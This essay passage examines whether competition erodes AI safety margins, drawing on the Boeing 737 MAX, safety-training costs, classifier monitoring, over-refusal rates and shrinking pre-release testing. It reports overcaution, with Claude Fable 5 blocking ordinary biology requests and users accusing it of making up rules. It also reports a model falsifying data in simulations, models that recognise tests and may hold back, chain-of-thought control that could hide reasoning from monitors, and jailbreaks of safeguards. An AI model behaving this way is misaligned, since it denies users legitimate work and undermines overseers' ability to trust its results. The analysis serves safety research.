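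Neither account establishes how much competition matters. Rasmussen and Vaughan both started from disasters, so they learned little about organisations that faced the same pressures and did not drift, or that drifted without an accident. A tight budget can also cause drift without any rival. What a lab does when it gets ahead could help to separate the explanations. If it shortened its tests only to keep up, it should lengthen them again, but if it has come to see short tests as normal, it would leave them as they are.

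### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both, a faulty sensor reading set off software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down. Investigators had access to Boeing's internal documents and messages, so they could examine the company's motives in unusual detail.

Boeing built the 737 MAX, and hurried to do so, because of competition from Airbus. In December 2010, Airbus launched the A320neo, a version of its existing A320 with more efficient engines. Boeing responded in August 2011 by putting new engines on the 737, a design from the 1960s, instead of developing a new aircraft. The larger engines changed how the plane handled, and Boeing added the MCAS software to compensate. In its final report (2020), the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure listed the pressure to compete with the A320neo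 first among the report's themes and said that it had led to extensive efforts to cut costs and keep to the schedule.

Boeing also faced pressure from airlines, which wanted their existing 737 pilots to fly the new model without expensive simulator training. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required that training. This gave Boeing a reason to play down MCAS.

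The committee attributed much of the rest to Boeing's engineering, its secrecy and weak oversight. MCAS relied on a single sensor, although Boeing had used two in the version for a military tanker. Boeing assumed that pilots would react to a malfunction within four seconds, and did not tell the FAA that one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator. Boeing employees also did much of the certification work on the FAA's behalf, which gave them a conflict of interest. In 2019, Indonesia's transport safety committee named nine factors that contributed to the first crash. They included a badly calibrated replacement sensor and incomplete maintenance records, but not competition with Airbus.

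Airbus faced the same rivalry and also put new engines on an old design, without a comparable disaster. Competition alone cannot explain the 737 MAX crashes, though Boeing was the company trying to catch up. The 20-month grounding in the United States cost Boeing far more than a second sensor would have, but the prospect of such losses did not protect passengers because Boeing had not expected the failure.

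### What decides the direction

Competition improves the qualities that buyers can see and want. It kept store shelves stocked, but it also helped polluting cars pass emissions tests, because their owners wanted them to pass. Being able to see quality isn't enough to protect it if the reward goes to whoever is first, as it does in structural biology, even though anyone can look up a structure's quality scores. AI customers notice a model's speed and refusals but not how thoroughly the lab tested it, so they can't see most of the safety margins discussed here.

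Incentives for safety also depend on who suffers when it fails. *Stealing Deposits*, a study of American banks in the early 20th century, found that depositors strictly disciplined uninsured banks because their own savings were at risk. It also found that deposit insurance removed this discipline and increased risk. An AI lab has a similar incentive to prevent failures that damage its customers' work, since those customers can leave. The incentive is weaker when a model helps someone attack a stranger. In a catastrophe, the lab would suffer too, but it would bear only a small part of the harm.

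The prospect of future profits makes a firm more cautious only if caution helps preserve them. A bank that refuses a gamble keeps its franchise. An AI lab may also expect enormous profits, but if it believes they will go to whoever leads, slowing down could lose them just as an accident could. Google can draw on profits from its other businesses, but labs that depend on investors have less to fall back on. In that respect, they are more like Rose's smaller airlines or the new garages in New York than like an established bank.

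The last condition is an inspector who does not depend on the firm. Airlines became more competitive without becoming more dangerous under a regulator that could ground them. Garages that needed drivers' business were lenient inspectors, and the FAA relied on Boeing's own staff to check much of the 737 MAX. The AI industry only partly meets this condition. METR and the UK AI Security Institute do not compete for a lab's customers, but they generally depend on the lab for access and cannot block a release. In the United States, where most of the leading labs are based, labs do not need a government agency's approval before selling a model. If labs could also choose and pay their evaluators in a competitive market, the evaluators would have the same reason as the garages to be lenient.

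## What evaluations, monitoring and refusals cost

A lab under competitive pressure has little to gain by cutting a safety margin that costs almost nothing. Researchers and labs have measured the costs of several margins, but in different units: lower test scores, extra computing power, harmless requests refused and weeks of delay. One kind of monitoring has become about 95 percent cheaper since early 2025, while a delay of the same length probably costs a lab more than it did then.

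### Capability lost in safety training

*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) credits a 2021 paper led by Amanda Askell with the first study of the alignment tax. InstructGPT was an encouraging result in 2022 because customers preferred it to similar models without alignment training.

But customers' preferences and test scores can diverge. OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains it to give the kind they prefer. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), a later study found that this method made models worse at translation, reading comprehension and general question answering. Researchers have since found ways to reduce the loss, but the survey reports that a slight loss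 remains.

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before answering, can lose much more. In *Safety Tax*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) gave safety training to three openly available reasoning models built on the same base model. They trained on 1,000 examples of harmful questions, going through them five times. One set, DirectRefusal, taught the model to refuse after a short, fixed piece of reasoning, while the other, SafeChain, contained long reasoning.

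They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the harmful answers. To measure ability, they used competition mathematics (AIME24), PhD-level science questions (GPQA) and a broader set of mathematics problems (MATH500). These are the results for one of the models, s1.1-32B, in percent:

| Stage | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
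| After reasoning training | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| SafeChain added | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |
| DirectRefusal added | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |

*SAVeR²* (2026) defines the safety tax as the drop in reasoning performance after safety training, or zero if there is no drop. By that definition, SafeChain's tax was 7.1 points and DirectRefusal's was 30.9, more than the model had gained from reasoning training. Choosing DirectRefusal over SafeChain would reduce harmful answers from 31 percent to 1 percent but lower accuracy by another 24 points, and a lab with close competitors could hardly sell a model that much less accurate.

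The averages give a lot of weight to AIME24, which has only 30 problems. The ten-point drop there under SafeChain is three problems, while the drop on the 500 problems of MATH500 is 4.2 points. Losing accuracy also doesn't guarantee a safer model. LIMO32B, another of the models, lost eight points on GPQA after SafeChain training, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5 to 30.5 percent.

Much of the loss may come from how the model learns to refuse. The third model, a version of DeepSeek's R1, lost only one point on GPQA after SafeChain training. Huang and colleagues suggest that it lost so little because the SafeChain examples came from a larger DeepSeek model and so resembled the smaller model's own reasoning. But it also became only a little safer, as its harmful answers fell from 51 to 42 percent. Other researchers have tried to protect reasoning by freezing the parts of the network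 that matter most for it, or by choosing training examples of moderate difficulty, as in *SAVeR²*.

These experiments are a poor guide to how much capability the leading labs lose by making their models safer. Huang and colleagues added safety training at the end, in a run of 10 to 15 minutes on eight chips. DeepSeek's report on R1 describes a final stage meant to make the model more helpful and harmless while refining its reasoning, and a lab with months to work on the problem can presumably do better than Huang and colleagues did. The experiments do show that a crude method substantially reduces capability, which matters for a lab in a hurry.

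### Extra computing power for monitoring

Anthropic protects some of its models with classifiers, smaller AI systems that read a conversation and block it if it seems to concern, for example, making biological weapons. They are mainly meant to stop jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that nobody fully broke the prototype in more than 3,000 hours of attempts. But the prototype refused too many harmless requests and used so much computing power that it might not have been practical to deploy.

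An improved version increased the computing power needed to run the model by 23.7 percent. It also raised the refusal rate for harmless requests by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 extra refusals in the 5,000 conversations Anthropic sampled, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. The share of jailbreak attempts that succeeded in automated tests fell from 86 to 4.4 percent.

Anthropic described these costs as minimal at the time, but a year later its researchers wrote in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) that the overhead and the refusals "limited the deployment viability" of the system. They first made it more accurate by having one classifier read each answer together with the request, which raised the cost by about half, and then looked for savings.

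Most of the first saving came from updating the classifier and running it more efficiently, which cut its cost by about two thirds. The rest came from not using it on everything. A small classifier reads every exchange at about a third of the large one's cost, and passes on the roughly 10 percent that look suspicious. On these rounded figures, the average cost per exchange is

0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43

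of what it would cost to run the large classifier every time, and the small one accounts for 77 percent of it. The next step was to replace the small classifier with a probe, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The model has already done these computations, so the probe costs almost nothing to run.

| System | Extra computing cost | Serious weaknesses found per million test queries |
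|---|---|---|
| Original classifiers | 24% | 19 |
| One classifier for request and answer | about 36% | 9 |
| Two stages | about 7% | 9 |
| Two stages with probes | about 1% | 5 |

The two middle percentages are the original overhead multiplied by the ratios that Cunningham and colleagues report. They are rough, because the percentage also depends on the size of the model the classifiers protect. The final figure is from Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* and applies to Claude Opus 4, one of Anthropic's larger models at the time.

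Refusals fell too. In a month's trial on real traffic, the final system flagged 0.05 percent of exchanges. Anthropic calls this the refusal rate on harmless requests, but Cunningham and colleagues describe it more carefully as a flag rate from a shadow deployment, in which a system runs alongside the product without blocking anyone.

In this case, commercial pressure made a safeguard cheaper without weakening it. But the research took almost a year, and the testing alone took over 1,700 hours, about a year's work for one person. A lab that needed the safeguard in the meantime had to use the more expensive version or go without.

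The 1 percent also covers only a narrow set of dangers. It doesn't include reading a model's reasoning for signs of reward hacking, or checking everything an AI agent does during a task that lasts hours. Suppose such a monitor costs 5 percent as much to run as the model it watches. Checking every record then adds 5 percent to the lab's computing bill, and checking one in ten adds 0.5 percent. If the lab normally checks one in ten, keeping enough spare capacity to check them all when something looks wrong costs the other 4.5 percent. A lab would save more by cutting this margin than by cutting the 1 percent, but the saving is still small compared with the losses that a crude form of safety training can cause.

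### Harmless requests refused

Published rates of over-refusal range from a small fraction of 1 percent to more than half, mainly because testers measure different things. Some count how many of a fixed set of harmless prompts a model refuses. Others count how often safeguards intervene in ordinary use, where most requests are about everyday things like recipes or spreadsheets and give little reason to refuse. A model that rarely refuses in ordinary use can still refuse so many of a virologist's legitimate questions that it is useless for their work.

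*RefusalBench* (2026) tested many models on the same biology research prompts, which ranged from harmless to dual-use, meaning that the answers could help with either research or weapons. Across all models and prompts, 30.2 percent of responses were refusals. Counting failures to respond raises the figure to 31.5 percent, and also counting answers that were only partly helpful raises it to 47.3 percent. The refusal rate varied even more between models, from 0.6 percent each for DeepSeek V3.2, Llama 3.3 70B and Amazon Nova Pro to 94.9 percent for Kimi K2.6. Three models refused more than half of the harmless prompts.

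A low refusal rate isn't necessarily good. A model that refuses 0.6 percent of all the prompts must be answering nearly all the dual-use ones as well. The better test is whether the model can tell the two apart, and *BioFirewall* (2026) gives separate rates for three Claude models that had to screen biological sequences for hazards:

| Model | Toxins refused | Harmless sequences refused |
|---|---|---|
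| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |

Sonnet and Opus refused toxins at rates within the margin of error of each other, but Opus refused only about a sixth as many harmless sequences, a difference larger than the margin of error. Over-refusal therefore comes partly from a model's failure to tell harmless sequences from dangerous ones, and a lab can reduce it by improving the model without giving up any protection. The task was itself a safety check, so even the refusals of toxins got in the way of useful work.

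Anthropic's own tests are consistent with this. On cybersecurity coding tasks, Anthropic found that Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones. Anthropic reports that the larger Opus 5 handled harmful requests well and had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model.

Some over-refusal is deliberate. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it set the classifiers to let through only requests that looked very clearly safe, knowing that they would also catch requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls this a "safety margin" and says it was much larger than in any earlier launch. In the month before the release, Anthropic also doubled the number of people working on cybersecurity safeguards by moving staff from other teams.

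Users whose requests set off the classifiers got an answer from a weaker model, Opus 4.8, so a blocked request still had some value. Anthropic said that this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions on average, but some users were affected much more than others. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that the company launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked, so a biologist would have gotten the weaker model nearly every time, while a novelist would almost never have gotten it.

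In Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Anthropic's head of product management, Dianne Penn, called the launch settings "deliberately more conservative", and the company expected to block fewer harmless requests in the future. In August, Anthropic reported that an update had cut the number of biology requests Fable 5 handed to a weaker model by about 85 percent in the company's own tests. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

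Anthropic says the margin shrank here because it had a better classifier. A lab could reduce complaints just as much by moving the threshold instead, and users would notice no difference.

### Do refusals drive users away?

Users do complain about refusals. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected posts from users whose questions about school biology and cancer research had set off the safeguards. Some of them threatened to cancel their subscriptions. In Android Authority's *I used to love Claude* (2026), a columnist described Claude refusing to help with a short story about aliens and religion, then agreeing when given the same prompts in a new conversation. The columnist had thought about moving to Google's Gemini because it was better value, not because of the refusal.

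According to RBC-Ukraine's *Claude сам собі вигадує правила* ("Claude makes up its own rules"), some users doing AI research had similar complaints and accused Claude of sabotaging their work. An Anthropic spokesman denied this and blamed errors and excessive caution, but he confirmed that the company had limited some research abilities in Fable 5.2 that could have greatly sped up AI development. These users are potential competitors, so the restriction might benefit Anthropic commercially as well as protect the public.

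None of these reports measures how many customers left because of refusals, and angry posts are a poor substitute for that count. In August 2026, Anthropic began adding invisible watermarks to Claude's text, and users posted screenshots of their cancelled accounts. But Shah (2026) notes in *Claude watermark backlash drives users to cancel subscriptions* that Anthropic had earlier reported no statistically significant rise in cancellations. The company has an obvious interest in saying so, and its statement came before some of the complaints. Still, a few hundred publicized cancellations could easily be too few to detect among a large number of subscribers.

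A lab loses more business by refusing requests when competitors offer alternatives, as may have happened with DALL·E 2. A biologist who can't use Fable 5 can try a model that refuses almost nothing, but such models are less capable. Refusals should therefore lose a lab the least business when its model is far ahead. Armstrong's race has the same relationship between lead and safety.

Anthropic was also choosing between two safety margins. Anthropic says the alternative to blocking biology was to hold back the whole model, which would have delayed general access by "weeks or months." It accepted a large number of refusals, and the complaints that came with them, to avoid that delay.

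### A delay of six weeks

The cost of extra testing time is harder to estimate, because nobody observes what a lab would have earned in the weeks it waited. One approach is to compare the delay with how long a model stays ahead. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines many test results into a single index of AI capability. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the top place on the index changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median model held it for about seven weeks.

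Suppose a lab finishes a model that would lead for seven weeks if released immediately, but holds it back for six weeks of further testing. If rivals keep to their own schedules, the model leads for one week, 86 percent less time than it would have. With the same delay, a model that would have led for five weeks never leads.

A six-week delay would have used up 12 percent of GPT-4's lead, which lasted about a year, but slightly under half of the lead held by OpenAI's o1, which lasted a little over three months. If being first is what brings in customers, a fixed period of testing has become several times more expensive since 2023.

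How much of its lead a lab would lose to a six-week delay depends on how that lead is measured. On LMArena, a site where people vote on answers from competing models, AIGazine reports that the average leader stays on top for only about 35 days, so the delay would use up all of that time. But most leaders take several months to drop out of the top five, so a lab that needs only to be among the best would lose a much smaller share of its time. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. A lab worried mainly about these free alternatives would lose about a third of its head start.

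The top-ranked model can also change because of differences too small for customers to notice. Epoch AI estimates that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so six weeks of progress is worth about 1.6 points, well within the uncertainty of a single model's score. In one edition of the index, Claude Fable 5 scored 161.0, with a plausible range of 158 to 169, and GPT-5.5 Pro, which OpenAI had released seven weeks earlier, scored 161.3. On these figures Fable 5 never led, but Anthropic still charged twice as much for it as for its Opus models.

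Tenure is therefore only a rough proxy for lost revenue. Businesses that have built their software around one lab's model don't switch every seven weeks, and while the lab waits, it can go on selling the old one. Here is an example with invented numbers. A new model earns 100 a week while it leads, for seven weeks, and 60 a week for the following 19, after which the lab replaces it. Over the half-year it brings in

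7 × 100 + 19 × 60 = 1,840

If the lab releases it six weeks late and sells the old model at 50 a week until then, it earns

6 × 50 + 1 × 100 + 19 × 60 = 1,540

The lab has lost six sevenths of its lead but only 16 percent of its revenue. The revenue loss would be greater if customers who left during the delay didn't return, and smaller if the lab lacked the computing power to serve many more customers.

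In some ways, a regular testing period harms a lab less than an unplanned delay. A lab that adds six weeks of testing to every model still releases as many models a year, but each one comes out six weeks later than it could have, so the lab's products are always about 1.6 index points behind what it has already built. The lab can plan its sales and computing power around this. An unplanned delay also upsets customers who were expecting the model and leaves idle the chips that the lab had set aside for it.

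### Does safety sell?

All these figures measure safety as a cost. Many people in the industry would object that customers want a model that does what they ask and doesn't embarrass them, and that large companies in particular will pay for one they can trust. If so, competition should protect safety margins, just as it keeps supermarket shelves stocked.

InstructGPT is still the most direct evidence, but it concerns alignment training that makes a model more useful, and most customers never ask a question that a safer model should refuse. Sales to large companies are weaker evidence, because these companies will buy a model that writes good code whether or not its maker is careful. A lab can therefore have both careful safety work and many business customers without one having led to the other.

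There is better evidence that safeguards can let a lab sell a model it would otherwise have to restrict. Anthropic offered the same underlying model to the general public as Fable 5, with strong safeguards, and only to a small group of trusted partners as Mythos 5, with fewer. If Anthropic would not have released the model widely without the stronger safeguards, all of Fable 5's revenue is due to them.

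Developers can also lose out when safeguards fail. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government restricted exports of both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality, so it suspended access for everyone until 1 July. Those 19 days were more than a third of the median time a model spends at the top.

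It is less clear that this rewarded safety. Anthropic tested other models and found that several weaker ones, including some from competitors, could identify the same software flaws, yet the order applied only to Anthropic's. Anthropic responded with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. The government's pressure therefore increased a safety margin and inconvenienced users, but the margin was one that outsiders could quickly test. Nothing in the episode would have rewarded a lab for spending longer on tests that outsiders could not see.

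Customers can also reward behaviour that conflicts with safety. In the experiment by El and Zou described earlier, optimising models for sales made their marketing more deceptive.

One way to sort safety margins is by whether customers would pay for them in a year when nothing went wrong. They would readily pay for training a model to follow instructions. They would also pay for better discrimination between harmful and harmless requests, because it removes refusals that annoy people. They would pay for some monitoring, since a monitor that catches a model faking a successful software test saves them from broken code. A monitor that looks for weapons research does nothing for an ordinary user, but at 1 percent of computing cost, it gives developers little financial reason to drop it.

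The broad refusals around Fable 5 fail. They protect people who aren't customers, and the customers whose requests are refused can see exactly what they are missing. Anthropic has both a commercial and a scientific reason to narrow the refusals, and outsiders will find it hard to tell which one it acts on.

Extra weeks of testing mostly fail as well. They may reveal faults that would have annoyed customers, but a lab can learn of many of those from complaints after release. Tests for dangerous abilities or hidden misbehaviour matter most for harms that customers would never trace to a short testing schedule. A lab that switched off its weapons classifiers would save about 1 percent of its computing cost. In the example above, a lab that skipped the six-week delay would earn 19 percent more over the half-year, and its customers would be pleased to have the model sooner.

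## How long models are tested before release

If competition erodes safety margins, testing time should be among the first to shrink, because a lab loses revenue by waiting and its customers can't tell whether it waited. According to public accounts, OpenAI's testing time fell from six months for GPT-4 in 2023 to days for its reasoning model o3 in 2025. Outsiders know much less about other labs, and the OpenAI figures do not all measure the same thing.

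A testing period can mean the whole time between the end of training and release, when a lab tests a model, fixes the problems it finds and tests again. It can also mean the time one team inside the lab has for its own evaluations, or the time an external evaluator has access to the model. The same model's testing period might be ten weeks by the first measure, two weeks by the second and three days by the third. Comparing one model's ten weeks with another's three days could therefore suggest that testing time had fallen sharply when it had not changed.

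### Testing periods on record

Of the evaluators in the table, Apollo Research tests AI systems for deception and sabotage, Irregular tests their hacking ability, and SecureBio and Sequitur Research test their knowledge of biology that has dangerous uses. AISI is the UK AI Security Institute. Dashes mark missing information.

| Model and release | Tester | Time | Version tested | Not checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
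| GPT-4, March 2023 | OpenAI and others | Six months | — | — |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | OpenAI | About a week | — | — |
| o3, April 2025 | OpenAI staff and outside groups | Days | Near-final versions, according to OpenAI | Some misuse tests, reportedly run only on older models |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | AISI | — | Safeguards before OpenAI's last changes | Final safeguards |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo | Three days | Near-final version | Whether good behaviour in tests carries over to real use |
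| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | AISI | "Limited" | Pre-release version | How well monitors work when the model acts as an agent |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | — | — | — | — |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | AISI, Irregular, SecureBio, Sequitur | — | For AISI, a version without cyber safeguards | Upper limit of its hacking ability |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Gemini 4 Neon, November 2026 | — | — | — | — |

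The GPT-4o figure comes from press reports and is the least informative of the four, because it is unclear which tests the week included. The o3 figure comes with much more detail.

### The Financial Times report

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had sharply cut the time and money it spent on safety testing, citing eight people familiar with the matter. According to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary by Investing.com, OpenAI was about to release o3 and had recently given staff and outside groups just days for their evaluations. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* contrasts this with the six months OpenAI had spent testing GPT-4.

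The sources also complained about what OpenAI tested. Asking a model to help make a biological weapon reveals little about whether it could, because it may refuse. In a more demanding test, the lab first fine-tunes the model (trains it further on specialised material) and then measures what it can do. These tests need custom datasets and outside experts. OpenAI had committed to running them, but the Financial Times reported that it had done so only on older, less capable models. In its safety report on o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, OpenAI said the older GPT-4o could solve a particular biological task after fine-tuning, but gave no such result for any newer model. A reasoning model might do much better than GPT-4o after the same training.

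Another complaint was about testing checkpoints instead of final models. Checkpoints are versions of a model that a developer saves during training. If a lab keeps training after the tests, its customers get a model that nobody has tested. A former technical employee called this bad practice, while OpenAI said its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models. But testing a checkpoint lets testers start earlier and may give them more days in total. The practice reduces safety only if the later training changes something the tests would have caught, and outsiders can't tell whether it did without testing both versions.

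OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. OpenAI also said that there was no standard requirement for fine-tuning, and that it followed best practice and documented what it did. As The Decoder reports it, OpenAI disputed criticism of how thorough the tests were, but not of how long they took.

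Some of the sources blamed competition, saying OpenAI wanted to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. Investing.com also mentions DeepSeek and other new Chinese companies. Because these sources were involved in the testing, their accounts are better evidence of motive than a schedule alone. One current tester, whose own testing time had shrunk, thought the trend was going the wrong way as models became more dangerous. "This is when we should be more cautious, not less," the tester said, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*.

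But the sources were anonymous, and people who feel rushed have more reason to call a journalist than people who had enough time. Testers also know their deadlines better than the reasons for them. OpenAI's managers may have set short deadlines to keep up with Google, or because they thought the old tests took longer than necessary. The contrast with GPT-4 fits the race models, in which a leader takes more precautions when its rivals are further behind. GPT-4 led for about a year after its release, longer than any model OpenAI released in 2025. But GPT-4 may also have needed more testing time because OpenAI knew less in advance about what it could do than it did with o3, and had fewer ready-made tests for it.

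### The fix that AISI could not confirm

A universal jailbreak works on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned for each. In April 2026, AISI looked for one in GPT-5.5, which OpenAI was releasing to the general public. AISI's experts found one after six hours of work, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026).

AISI also rated GPT-5.5 the most capable model on individual cyber tasks. It could complete a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic had restricted a similarly capable model to selected partners, whereas OpenAI relied on safeguards to keep ordinary users from using GPT-5.5's dangerous abilities.

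OpenAI said it had dealt with the jailbreak, and that other outside testers had confirmed that the final safeguards blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak. AISI could not verify OpenAI's claim because it was not able to test those safeguards properly. Shakeel Hashim, who wrote the Transformer article, acknowledges that the fix may well have worked and that OpenAI had other protections, such as banning accounts that trigger too many warnings. He objects that the public had to take the company's word for it.

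A short test can prove that a safeguard is weak, but a safeguard that passes may still be weak. AISI's experts found the jailbreak in six hours, but if they had found nothing, OpenAI would have learned only that the safeguards could withstand six hours of attack. Testers therefore need time after a fix as well as before it. Suppose an evaluator takes three days to find a flaw, the lab takes a week to repair it, and the evaluator needs another three days to attack the repair. If the lab schedules only the first three days of testing, it will learn about the flaw but release a repaired system that the evaluator hasn't tested.

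Hashim's account doesn't establish that a shortage of time caused the gap in this case, since limited access or a technical fault could have had the same effect. The case is good evidence that OpenAI was willing to release the model without AISI's confirmation, but weaker evidence that a rival hurried it into doing so.

### Three days with GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is unusually specific about how long an outside evaluator had to test the model. Apollo had access to a near-final version for three days, and on two of them it could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts.

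In one of Apollo's simulations, the model worked as a researcher and could falsify data. It did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. When the prompt explained the harm that inaccurate data would do, the newer model did not falsify data in any of 20,000 runs.

Allowing for chance variation across the 10,000 runs, the rate in this simulation is probably between 0.1 and 0.3 percent. But at the two highest reasoning settings, 41 and 51 percent of GPT-6 Astra's samples contained references to being in a test. Because of this awareness and the short testing window, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction.

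Another 100,000 runs would have narrowed the range but not solved this problem. Apollo would have needed to know how the model behaves when it does not suspect it is being tested. To find out, evaluators have to build a more convincing scenario, read the model's reasoning for signs of suspicion, and revise the scenario if they find any. They can do very little of that in three days.

AISI had a similar difficulty, and said that limited testing time had reduced the depth of its analysis. It completed four tests of how easily a monitor could follow Astra's reasoning, and some results were worrying. Astra followed instructions about how to write its chain of thought 93 percent of the time, compared with 48 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which suggests that it would be better at hiding something from a monitor. The natural next step was to check whether monitors still worked when Astra carried out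 long tasks with tools, but AISI did not finish those tests.

AISI was in roughly the same position as the hypothetical lab with a negative margin in the first section. OpenAI released the model anyway, with its own monitoring system, on the grounds that its other tests showed better alignment than before.

Outside testing of GPT-6 Astra was hurried but broad. SecureBio tested several versions, including one with its refusals removed. Irregular gave the model 226 problems in one suite alone, and four private companies tried to break its safeguards. None of them found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one. OpenAI also deserves credit for publishing its evaluators' complaints, since nobody would otherwise know about the three days.

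### What automation can speed up

OpenAI's defence in 2025 was that automated testing needs less time, and that defence has become stronger since. For GPT-6 Astra, one part of OpenAI's automated search for jailbreaks used the equivalent of about 200,000 GPU-hours on an A100, an older Nvidia chip. One A100 would take about 23 years to do that work, but 1,000 could do it in a little over eight days. The figure excludes the computing power used by the AI systems that carried out the attacks.

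Automated testing also finds behaviour too rare for people to find by hand. OpenAI replayed 54,218 coding tasks that its own employees had given to earlier models, with another AI system simulating the tools. Its monitor flagged 34 of Astra's responses as seriously misaligned, or about one in 1,600. A team that read 300 responses would most likely have seen none. With tests like these, testers can learn more in a week in 2026 than they could in several months in 2023.

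Other kinds of testing have steps that must happen in sequence. OpenAI asked GPT-6 Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used web browser. It succeeded after 29 hours, but experts then discovered that this copy of the browser lacked some of its normal protections. They had the model try again on the official version, which took another 12 hours. Even if OpenAI had run 100 attempts at once, the second round could not have started until someone noticed the problem with the first. The two rounds took 41 hours in total, more than half the time Apollo had.

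Building a good test takes even longer. AISI spent five months on Zero Energy, a simulated company network, and expected that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. A typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. Of two earlier models, GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time, and GPT-6 Astra had solved the test in every run it finished.

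Running the test was therefore quick and cheap, but the test was already too easy when AISI first used it. In The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*, the institute calls its results "a floor, not a ceiling", because a model that solves everything may be capable of much more. To find out how much more, AISI would have to build a harder test. If that also took five months, labs would release several more models before it was ready.

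Someone also has to check that an automated test measures what it should, because problems can go unnoticed until a person looks closely. One test that OpenAI had used on earlier models asked the model to pick out the proteins that bind to a target, without knowing how many there were. OpenAI's staff read transcripts and discovered that some versions of Astra had worked out the number from a label left in the test's software. OpenAI has since retired the test. It also corrected the published results of a health test 19 days after release because of a faulty setup. Neither mistake seems to have mattered much for safety.

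The most serious weakness is that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested. In research that METR's *Notes* summarise, Girit, Hariharan and Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake. Such a model could behave well in alignment tests and differently elsewhere. An automated testing system would then record thousands of reassuring results.

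GPT-6.2 Astra may illustrate why spare testing time is useful. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that OpenAI's biology tests showed very little progress since GPT-6 Astra, but Sequitur's showed large improvements. He suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back, though the evaluators may have measured different skills. Spare weeks give evaluators time to investigate a disagreement like this.

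Automation is therefore a good reason for shorter testing when testers know what they are looking for and a computer can recognise it, but a poor one for long tasks, new kinds of danger and models that behave differently in tests. These cases also become more common as models improve.

### Longer tasks and faster progress

METR measures a model's ability by its time horizon, which is the time a skilled person would need for tasks the model completes 50 percent of the time. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes, a record in late 2025. For tasks it completed 80 percent of the time, the horizon was only 27 minutes.

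The upper limit of METR's estimate was more than 20 hours, which METR thought was probably noise from having too little data. The Decoder mentions a sample of just 14. Long tasks take a lot of work to create because people have to do them first. Having three people attempt each of 20 five-hour tasks takes 300 hours of skilled work. With 50-hour tasks, it takes 3,000 hours, or 75 working weeks for one person.

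The LessWrong post *METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates from METR's data that time horizons have been growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024, and predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027. Even at the older rate, evaluators would need much longer tasks every year to find a model's limits. They can prepare many of these tasks before a model arrives, so the extra work need not all fall in the weeks before release. But they may prepare tasks of the wrong difficulty, as Zero Energy shows.

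METR has also measured how quickly Anthropic is improving its models. METR staff worked at the company from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to interviews, computing data and results from unreleased models. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they concluded that Anthropic had made roughly two years of progress at its earlier pace in one year. On Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

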